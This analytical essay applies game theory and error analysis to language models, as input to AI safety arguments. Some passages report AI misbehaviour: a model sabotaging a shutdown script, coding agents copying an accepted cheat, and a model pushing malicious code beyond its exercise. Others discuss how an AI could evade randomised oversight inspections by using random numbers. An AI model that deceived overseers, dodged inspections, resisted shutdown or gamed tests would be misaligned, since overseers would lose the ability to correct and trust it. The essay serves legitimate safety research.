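Whether an alignment argument needs a measure of habitual depth or of capacity depends on its purpose. The deception argument is usually a forecast, so it needs habitual depth in conditions like those of deployment. Nobody will tell the system how its overseers reason or ask it to think about them, so showing that it can follow a ten-step chain on request doesn't show that it will do so unprompted. An argument that a safeguard will hold needs capacity, because the safeguard can fail if the system thinks far enough ahead just once. For example, if a system reasons about its overseer's expectations in 6% of its tasks, independently of one another, there is a 95% chance that it does so at least once in 50 tasks.

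For either purpose, it is a mistake to assume that a capable system reasons at some low, fixed level. Most of the evidence for such levels comes from older models, from prompts that discouraged reasoning, or from games that can't reveal deeper reasoning. The assumption also attributes to the system a false belief it can never correct, since a level-2 player keeps expecting a level-1 opponent no matter how often that opponent surprises it. It can also make a system look safer than it is. In the deception game, an analyst who assumed level 2 would predict compliance from a level-3 system, which would actually deceive.

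I would instead assume that the system responds to its beliefs about its overseer, up to the greatest depth of reasoning that anyone has elicited from it with good prompts, tools and training. These experiments don't measure how often it would do this unprompted, because none of the opponents was an overseer. The closest evidence is the test described earlier, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered, without being asked, whether it was being evaluated. That is only the first step in reasoning about an overseer.

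## Telling random error from other departures from ideal play

Quantal response models a player's mistakes as random, and whether an AI system's mistakes are random matters for safety. Suppose a system takes a harmful option in 5% of runs. If each run is an independent draw, about five of a hundred copies given the same task will fail. If the system instead always fails on one prompt in twenty, its average error rate is the same, but a hundred copies given a bad prompt will all fail, and anyone who finds such a prompt can cause the failure at will.

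In recent experiments, language models' average choices in games often resemble quantal response or level-1 play, but most of the variation behind those averages comes from other sources, such as the order in which the prompt lists the options.

### A prize that shouldn't matter

In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play a version in which one prize is much larger than the rest. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave a similar game to language models. With the large prize at eight times the base prize, the payoffs are:

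| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row 8, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns 8*q* + (1 − *q*) on average from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom, so Top is better by 8*q* − 1. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns 1 − 2*p* more on average from Left than from Right. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players are indifferent between their two actions, so *q* is 1/8 and *p* is 1/2.

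Row's large prize therefore changes only how Column should play. If the prize were 2, both players should choose each action half the time. With a prize of 8, Column should play Left only 12.5% of the time, which makes Row's two actions equally good on average, and Row should still play Top half the time.

In a logit equilibrium, both players make errors and both allow for the other's:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(8q − 1)))

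q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

With λ at 1, Row plays Top about 84% of the time and Column plays Left about 33.5% of the time. Column's errors make Left more common than in the Nash equilibrium, so Top's expected payoff for Row is about 1.7 higher than the alternative's, and Row usually chooses it. Under quantal response, a player's choices shift with its own payoffs.

Row plays Top 50% of the time when λ is 0. This share peaks just below 85% when λ is about 1.2, then falls back towards 50% as λ rises further and both players approach the Nash equilibrium. An old complaint about quantal response equilibrium is that it can fit any behaviour. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that this is true only if errors may follow a different distribution for each action. If errors are independent and identically distributed, as in the logit rule, data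 can contradict the theory. In this game, Row playing Top 95% of the time would contradict it, provided both players have the same λ, because the predicted share never reaches 85%.

### What six models chose

Foster set the large prize at 2, 4 or 8 times a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, but paid out no money. Each prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and didn't ask the model to randomise or to maximise its earnings. Letters identified the actions, and twelve versions of each prompt varied the letters and their order. Three open-weight models answered each version 40 times and three commercial models 10 times, always in a new conversation. The table shows their choices at a multiplier of 8 when they reasoned before answering, with and without access to a random-number tool.

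| | Top as Row | Top as Row, with tool | Left as Column | Left as Column, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
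| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 1 | 84% | – | 33.5% | – |

Without the tool, each model chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of people who did in Goeree and Holt's experiment. The models respond to their own prize, which quantal response predicts and the Nash equilibrium does not. But they respond more strongly than a logit equilibrium with the same λ for both players allows.

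The theory still fails if each role has its own λ. Gemma would need a λ of about 33 as Row and 1.8 as Column. No value works for Qwen or Gemini, because as Column they played Left so rarely that Top was the worse choice for Row, and a logit player who knew this would choose Top less than half the time.

Adding risk aversion to quantal response doesn't help either. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) explained people's choices in a range of such games this way, but here it makes the fit worse because a risk-averse player values an unusually large prize less. If utility is the square root of the prize, the highest predicted share of Top at any λ drops from 85% to about 75%.

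The models may have held wrong beliefs about the other participant. Suppose Row assumes, as a level-1 player would, that Column picks at random, and Row then chooses by the logit rule. Top now looks better by 3, so Row chooses it 95.3% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.8% at λ = 2, which is almost exactly the range Foster observed.

The match does not hold when the multiplier is 4. Top then looks better by only 1, and quantal response with the same values of λ predicts Top in 73% to 88% of replies. Five of the six models chose Top in 97% to 99.8% of replies, and Gemini chose it in 64%. Under quantal response, mistakes should become more common when they reduce the payoff by less, but those five models made no more of them. A level-1 player who never makes errors would choose Top every time at either multiplier, which fits the five better.

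### Repeats and reasons

An average can't show whether a model varies its answer to the same prompt. The clearest example comes from a multiplier of 2, where the Nash equilibrium and the logit equilibrium both predict 50% for any λ. Gemma averaged 50.0% as Row because it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had listed each action first half the time. The other five models chose the first-listed action in at least 96% of replies. An opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice.

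For 65 of the 72 prompts at multipliers of 4 and 8, Gemma chose Top in all 40 repeats. That rules out a player who mixes evenly and the logit equilibrium at λ = 1, since a player who chose Top 84% of the time would give 40 identical answers to only about one prompt in a thousand. It doesn't rule out rare random slips. Gemma chose Top 99.75% of the time on average in these games, and a player who did so independently on each repeat would also be expected to give 40 identical answers to about 65 prompts.

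The models' written reasoning gives a better idea of how they reached their choices. Foster read 68 replies from the games with multipliers of 4 and 8. Gemma worked out the equilibrium mix correctly in all 16 of its replies, Qwen in all 12, and Haiku in 17 of 20. In each of these replies, the model then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

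This argument has some merit. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, Top and Bottom earn Row the same, so Row loses nothing by choosing Top once. But Row does worse when the opponent can predict the choice. A Column player who expects Top will play Right and earn 2, instead of the 1.5 it would average in equilibrium. Row then gets 1 instead of 1.875.

Five of Qwen's six Row replies justified Top by treating Column's two actions as equally likely, which is the level-1 assumption. But Qwen had already solved for the equilibrium in those replies, so the assumption isn't evidence of shallow reasoning. Gemini's replies matched level 1 when it was Row and level 2 when it was Column, so a single fitted level would misdescribe it. (A model's written reasons may also differ from whatever caused its choice, and the commercial models' providers return only summaries.)

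Gemma's and Haiku's choices did vary across repeats when they played as Column, and their average rates of choosing Left were fairly close to the equilibrium's 12.5%. In the replies Foster read, the models mostly justified choosing Right by its larger share in the equilibrium mix. When they chose Left, they had noticed that both actions earned Column the same and broke the tie in favour of the players' combined earnings. The frequency of Left thus depended on how often the model settled on each argument. Nothing in this process pushes that frequency towards 12.5%, so the models may not come as close to equilibrium in another game.

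Answers can also be noisy without being quantal. When Nemotron answered without reasoning, its replies to every prompt varied. Doubling the multiplier from 4 to 8 raised how often it chose Top only from 54% to 55%, but changing an action's label from W to Z made it choose that action 48 percentage points more often. An analyst who treated all of this variation as payoff-sensitive error would expect high stakes to reduce it, but these results give no reason to expect that.

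### Giving the models random numbers

A player can fail to randomize because it doesn't choose to, or because it can't produce the probabilities it has chosen. Foster separated these causes with a task that had no opponent and no prizes. Each model was told to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time when they reasoned first, so a model told to pick a letter 75% of the time picked it 100% of the time.

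Showing the models their earlier choices led some to fill quotas. Gemma, told to choose a letter one-third of the time, chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs of ten decisions. Independent draws would give exactly three in about 12 of the 48 runs. The averages improved, but an opponent who had counted Gemma's choices could often have predicted the last few.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it for nearly every decision. The average gap between stated and actual frequencies, previously 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points, fell to 0.9 to 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce.

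The tool helped less in matching pennies because the models also had to decide to randomise. Haiku used the tool in almost every decision and came close to equilibrium in both roles. Gemma requested a number in 98% of decisions at a multiplier of 2, where it had no reason to prefer either action, but in only about 2% at a multiplier of 8, where it kept choosing Top.

Earlier work found the same two difficulties. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models worked out the right strategy in an asymmetric matching pennies game but failed to carry it out. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to generate randomness. Weaker models in that study played deterministically whatever the prompt, while stronger ones could be prompted to randomise more, especially when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium.

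Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning a model's habits from half of its replies and exploiting them in the other half. Without the tool, the opponent earned 16% to 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model. With it, the gain was indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna, and 4% to 14% against the other four.

An analyst who relies on a limitation of AI systems should say what causes it and what would remove it. For example, a safety argument might assume that an AI system can't evade inspections unpredictably because language models are bad at randomising. That may be true of a model without tools, but a tool that returns one random number removed most of the difficulty, and any agent that can run code already has such a tool. Gemma still tended not to use the tool, but developers could probably change that with training or an instruction.

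The same limit affects overseers. In the inspection game described earlier, an overseer could deter deception by committing to inspect a random share of tasks. If the overseer is a language model that decides case by case, telling it to inspect 30% of tasks could lead it to inspect almost none. When told to choose a letter a quarter or a third of the time, four of the six models Foster tested never chose it, and the other two chose it less than 4% of the time. The software around the model should therefore select the tasks to inspect, using random numbers.

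### How a fitted λ misleads

Researchers sometimes report λ as a measure of how rational a model is. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked this practice in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* by correcting their earlier paper. Seven models had played 1,855 games, many of them rounds of a bluffing game in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims either that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If a player challenges an honest claim, the challenger loses 2 and the claimant gains 2.

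In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. Any claim of 3 or more is then a bluff one-third of the time, which leaves challengers indifferent, since 4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3. Among players whose number is 3 or lower, two-thirds bluff.

The first version of the paper put this rate at 34% and reported that the models converged to it. The 34% was calculated from payoffs that the game didn't use, and the convergence came largely from blank answers. Models that reasoned at length often used up their 1,024 tokens before answering, and the software recorded each blank as a claim of 1, which counts as honest. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the software recorded blanks as defection, so Kimi K2 appeared to have a λ of 1.10 and to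 time its defections well.

Among the five models that mostly gave real answers, bluffing rates with a number of 3 or lower ranged from 10.9% for GPT-4o-mini to 73.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates don't measure how noisy the models are when they lie. GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate was the furthest from equilibrium, yet it had the highest fitted λ in the bluffing game, 1.11, where a λ of zero should mean random choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fitted λ was zero for all six models that gave real answers, even though these models cooperated in at least 85% of rounds. The utilities used in the fit favoured defection in most rounds, so the fit treated steady cooperation as error, and λ can't go below zero. A consistent player whose preferences differ from the assumed ones can therefore look like a random player.

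As noted earlier, λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, which is a practical problem in Foster's game. With λ fixed at 0.01 per dollar and a multiplier of 8, the logit equilibrium has Row playing Top 57% of the time when the base prize is $10, 84% at $100 and 60% at $1,000. But a tenfold rise in the base prize moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 points. The models responded to the ratios between prizes, so a λ measured in one currency would be wrong in another.

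Sampling temperature can also distort a fitted λ. When Foster raised Qwen's temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 in the runs without reasoning, the less common action's average share of replies rose from 9% to 31%. An analyst who fitted λ to these replies could mistake the effect of temperature for a change in rationality.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several models of behaviour on games left out of the fitting. The simplest, a single bluffing rate for each language model with no strategic reasoning, predicted at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model. For GPT-4o-mini, it gave the observed choices a typical probability of about 70%, while the fitted quantal response model did no better than a coin toss. Always predicting a two-thirds bluffing rate, the equilibrium's rate for players whose number is 3 or lower, worked equally well for Haiku and DeepSeek V3, but only because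 their own rates were close to it. Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, although a player with a 3 never bluffs in that equilibrium.

The logit rule's failure here may be due to the utilities behind the λ estimates, which still came from the first version's mistaken payoffs. Bluffing rates can also change with the wording of the instructions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original instructions and 65% to 67% under two rewordings, while Haiku stayed near 59%. The original wording used the word "bluff" and the rewordings displayed the allowed range of claims, so it is unclear which change mattered. For these reasons, a λ from this game shouldn't be used to predict how often an AI system would deceive an overseer.

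### When players' choices are linked

Logit equilibrium has another restriction, which is that players err independently of one another. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, propose a version without it. They start from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. Zhao and colleagues allow small gains from disobedience. For each action *a* and each alternative *a′*, the joint probabilities ρ must satisfy

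Σ ρ(a, b) [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ γ(a)

where the sum runs over the other players' actions *b*, and γ(a) is the amount of slack. Many joint distributions may meet these conditions, and the theory picks the most spread-out one, meaning the one with the highest entropy. With no slack, this is a correlated equilibrium. With enough slack, every combination of actions is equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues fitted this model and logit equilibrium to twelve two-player games, using published human data and 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models. Their measure of misfit is zero for a perfect match. The new model's average misfit was 57% lower than logit's when people played people, and 3% lower (0.235 compared with 0.243) when AI played AI. Logit did better when humans played AI, but Zhao and colleagues had built those cases by multiplying separate human and AI frequencies, which makes the two players'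 choices independent.

The comparison gives the new model an advantage, because Zhao and colleagues scored both models on the data used to fit them, and the new model has more parameters. In a two-player game with two actions each, it has four adjustable slacks, while logit has one λ. A version with a single slack still beat logit on the human data, so the gain there doesn't come only from extra parameters. For AI play, the more important result is that both models fit badly. Their misfit was far higher for AI against AI than on the human games, where it was 0.004 and 0.009.

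Linked choices matter for AI systems because many copies of one model may work at once. In Foster's game, with the multiplier at 8 and no random numbers, two replies by the same model to the same Row prompt agreed 90% to 99% of the time. The copies had no mediator and no contact with one another, and agreed because they were the same model reading the same prompt. An equilibrium model can describe this pattern, but an overseer learns more by checking whether copies still agree when the prompt changes.

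### A test for random error

An analyst who wants to assume quantal response for a particular system can check the assumption in four steps.

1. **Repeat identical prompts.** Run each prompt at least 40 times in new conversations, at the temperature and with the tools the system will have in use. Keep the raw answers, and count blank or cut-off ones as missing. If the average is 50% but each prompt always gets the same answer, the system isn't choosing at random.

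2. **Permute the labels and the order.** Give each action every label and every position, and reword the instructions, as in the coherence tests described earlier. If a change that leaves the payoffs alone moves the choices more than a change in payoffs does, λ isn't measuring sensitivity to payoffs.

3. **Rescale the payoffs, then change their ratios.** Multiplying everything by ten shows whether λ has stable units. Making one mistake cheaper while leaving the rest alone tests the central claim of quantal response, that cheap mistakes are more common. Foster's change from a multiplier of 8 to 4 did this, and five of six models failed.

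4. **Predict unseen choices.** Fit λ on some games and score it on others with different payoffs, holding out whole games instead of single replies. Include a plain fitted rate, a level-1 player and a rule such as "choose the first option" among the rivals. If λ can't beat them, the analyst should use the rule that predicts best and look for the prompts on which it leads to harm.

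## Measuring how effort and errors change on longer tasks

Under resource rationality, a mistake can be rational if avoiding it would have taken more effort than it was worth. A resource-rational language model that reasons before it answers should reason longer when the improvement in the result justifies the extra effort, and switch methods when another method would give the same result with less effort. Experiments from 2026 found that models work longer on harder problems, but gave little evidence that they adjust their effort to the value of the work.

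Other experiments examine the errors that remain on long tasks. They have started a dispute over whether advanced AI will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no goal consistently.

### Checking every pair or crossing variables out

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tests the prediction about methods with a puzzle. The model sees a series of trials, each showing which of 3 to 16 variables are on and what the outcome is. Two of the variables determine the outcome through a known rule, such as AND (positive only if both are on) or XOR (positive only if exactly one is on). The model has to find those two variables. It can check each pair in turn against the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate whatever each one rules out.

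The experiment used 3,000 puzzles and four models, two from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen3 family. Another language model read the reasoning and classified the method, agreeing with human labels in 86% of a sample. The models mostly checked pairs when there were three variables, and shifted towards elimination as the number of variables grew. Under XOR and its opposite, XNOR, the DeepSeek models shifted less, and the Qwen models hardly ever used elimination.

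A rough count shows why this could be efficient. Sixteen variables make 120 pairs. Suppose eight of the variables are on in a given trial. Under AND, a positive outcome means both of the right variables are among those eight, so the model can rule out the other eight and the 92 pairs that include them. Under XOR, no outcome rules out any individual variable. A positive outcome rules out 56 pairs and a negative one 64, but the model has to remember which pairs are left. Checking pairs one at a time takes hardly any memory, so it may well be the more efficient method under XOR.

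Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the set of candidates shrinking too slowly under XOR. In this example, however, an average XOR trial rules out about 60 pairs, while an average AND trial rules out only about 43. The explanation works only if the main effort is keeping track of pairs, and nobody measured that effort.

This is a problem for their larger conclusion, that resource rationality emerges from long reasoning even when training doesn't penalise computation. The experiment shows that models adapt their method to the size and type of problem, but showing that they optimise a trade-off between effort and accuracy would require comparing how much reasoning each method takes, and how often it succeeds, on the same puzzles. Hu and colleagues measured effort by counting characters, and found longer answers for more variables, more trials and XOR-type rules. They didn't establish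 when one method starts to take less reasoning than the other, so the models could have switched well before or after that point.

There are also simpler explanations. The two models without reinforcement-learned reasoning made the same shift, so they may have learned it from worked solutions in their training data. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest that long reasoning may reflect a limited ability to hold intermediate results in attention rather than a deliberate use of resources. The number of possible pairs also explains little of the choice of method. Its explanatory power was 0.147 on a scale where 0 means none, and adding the number of trials raised this only to 0.160.

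### Reasoning past the best answer

A model that took into account the computation it uses would stop thinking when more thinking no longer helped. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested this by sampling answers from six models at successive points in their reasoning. By the end, accuracy was 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points below its peak, depending on the model. Most of the later steps changed nothing. The true loss may be smaller, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. A model also can't tell when it has reached its peak, and further checks can be worth making even if most of them change nothing.

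*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that 71% of 312 long answers from an open-weight reasoning model contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and that these answers were 12% less accurate than the rest. A model probably reconsiders more often on problems it finds hard, so this doesn't show that reconsidering causes mistakes.

Models also use a lot of reasoning on routine work. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) reports that reasoning let models count letters reliably, but the amount of reasoning they needed grew with the number of letters. A person who often does the same calculation learns to do it quickly, but a model's weights don't change while it reasons, so it has to work through the full calculation every time.

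### One budget for several problems

None of these experiments gave models a reason to save tokens. A shared budget does, because tokens spent on one problem are no longer available for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth and could answer in any order.

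The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, so later questions got far fewer tokens. The correlation between point value and tokens was only 0.11, and in the five-question exams it was zero. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower than with the same questions in reverse order. When told to plan, models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth the most points.

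Models spent more tokens on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.33 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. Fan and colleagues infer that once a model starts a hard question, it keeps going while it has tokens left. The same behavior would produce the longer answers in Hu and colleagues' puzzles, even if the model never weighed whether more reasoning was worth the tokens.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each contest had six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, which shared a budget of 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. The paper compared each score with the best score the model could have reached by dividing the same budget differently, estimated from its results on each problem alone. For the six main models, the best division scored higher in 71 of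 72 comparisons and tied in the other. With the tighter budget and no tools, for example, Opus 4.8 solved 0.60 programming problems per contest, but would have solved 1.88 with the best division.

This comparison is too hard on the models. The best division relies on success rates that no model could know in advance, and it favours problems on which the model was lucky in five trials. Wang and colleagues also report that an equal split would have beaten at least three of the six models at the looser budget without tools, but they count a problem as solved under the equal split if any recorded attempt solved it within an equal share of the budget. The effect of a problem's position is more convincing evidence of poor allocation. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was random.

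Agents with tools could see their remaining budget, and they usually came closer to the best division. Opus 4.8 matched it in mathematics at the tighter budget. Software around the model can also help, though not reliably. A rule that made agents look at every problem before taking a second action on any raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 problems, but lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04.

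A resource-rational system would make fewer errors when more is at stake. Fan and colleagues' results give no reason to expect this of current models, at least when the only sign of importance is a number in the prompt. An analyst who expects a model to make fewer errors on important tasks should test whether it does.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model that fails a task fails in the same way each time. They run the task repeatedly and divide the error into two parts:

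error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the results around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if every run makes the same mistake, and 1 if the mistakes have no consistent direction.

The arithmetic is simplest for programming. Hägele and colleagues score each unit test (a small automatic check of the code) as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and the correct score is always 1. If a model passes a test in a fraction *p* of its runs, then

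bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so on a single test that a model sometimes fails, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If the model improves from passing 20% of runs to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 20% to 90%.

For a set of tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Suppose a program has to pass 100 tests, and an older model always passes the same 60 and always fails the other 40. The table compares that model with two possible successors.

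| | Tests always passed | Other tests | Average pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 40, always failed | 60% | 0.400 | 0 | 0% |
| Successor A | 60 | 40, each passed in 80% of runs | 92% | 0.016 | 0.064 | 80% |
| Successor B | 92 | 8, always failed | 92% | 0.080 | 0 | 0% |

Successors A and B are equally accurate, and both are far more accurate than the older model. A's error-incoherence is 80%, up from 0% in the older model, while B's is 0%. Rerunning A often fixes its failures, but rerunning B doesn't help because it fails the same eight tests every time.

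### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs to fix, and questions about safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether a model wants to survive. In nearly all cases, they ran each task at least 30 times.

Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same task. Runs of above-median length had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, while average accuracy was about the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself may not be the cause. Longer runs may be more incoherent because a model that is wavering between answers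 is likely to write more.

Averaging several runs divides the variance by the number of runs and leaves the bias unchanged. If the variance is four times the squared bias, averaging four runs lowers error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. An agent can't average its runs this way once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

The effect of model size depended on the experiment. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose noisily.

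Hägele and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey by their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Five researchers ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI systems by intelligence. Six others ranked the same 60 by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Within each category, entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. The groups were small, and the six who ranked coherence disagreed widely. A more intelligent entity's goals are also harder to work out, so a company with many aims might look incoherent to an outsider when it isn't.

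In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network learned to predict the next step, and then had to follow its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance with network size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

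### Whether error-incoherence says anything about goals

Critics replied that error-incoherence has little to do with whether a system has coherent goals. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0% incoherent, the most coherent score possible. A model that passes a test in 99.9% of runs scores 99.9% incoherent, even though it almost never fails. A perfect player of a game like matching pennies has to vary its choices, and a measure that compares those choices with a fixed target would count the variation as error.

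The measure compares separate runs, so it can miss a goal that a system pursues within a single run. In the security incident described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise in 9 of 43 runs. If all 43 runs were repeats of one task, the 34 acceptable runs would make its error-incoherence 79%. Yet in the worst run, a rare and unpredictable failure, the model took several steps towards the single goal of getting its malicious code accepted.

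The critics also argue that the experiments don't settle how advanced AI will fail. Everyone makes more random mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason to expect misaligned goals to cause more errors there, so the random share of errors would rise with difficulty whether or not an AI is misaligned. Comparing runs of the same question doesn't fully answer this objection, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, which would be a fact about the question and not about the model. In the optimiser experiment, the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, which is little evidence about systems that are capable but have misaligned goals.

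Hägele and colleagues accepted some of these points. They acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their summary to make clear that they measure only the make-up of the error. In the revised version, they call the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence inconsistent, and the relationship between error-incoherence and length their most robust finding. They also replied that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. That is right when the system acts on its goal. But a system that waits until deployment to do so has no reason to fail a unit test, so it would add nothing to bias or variance in these experiments.

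Hägele and colleagues identify an exception to their forecast. If developers reward the wrong behaviour, a more capable model will produce it more reliably, and most of its error will be bias. They believe their tasks were mostly free of this problem, but other tasks have it. In the experiments described earlier, 94% of coding agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, so most of the error was consistent.

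Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, add that answers can vary for innocent reasons, such as a question with two reasonable readings or a model with no preference between the answers. They cite an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. The sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task.

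To exclude such causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions, most of them with high stakes or an obvious best answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow harmful data were less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Answering these questions didn't take a long sequence of actions, so the result doesn't settle how consistent models are on long tasks.

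Graham and colleagues also reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' data and found that larger models were more consistent by most conventional measures. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.06. Its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises from 25% to 75%. An analyst worried about accidents needs to know the variance itself, because it determines how often the system will do something unexpected.

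### Agents that finish week-long tasks

While this dispute went on, agents became able to complete much longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the usual measure. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

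In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal estimates that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

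The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between human experts would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

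If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 5-hour horizon would finish a 40-hour task only 0.4% of the time. Models that finish such tasks half the time must make far fewer fatal errors or repair far more of them. Error-incoherence can still rise on longer tasks, because it depends on whether a model fails in the same way each time, while the horizon depends on how often it fails.

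Two models with a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks can fail in different ways. One might always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the rest, which gives an error-incoherence of 0%. The other might succeed in half of its runs on every task, which gives 50%. Five independent attempts would give the second model a 97% chance of succeeding at least once on any of these tasks, but wouldn't help the first. High error-incoherence is therefore not reassuring when a system can try a harmful plan repeatedly without anyone noticing the failures.

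Agents perform much worse on ordinary research work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

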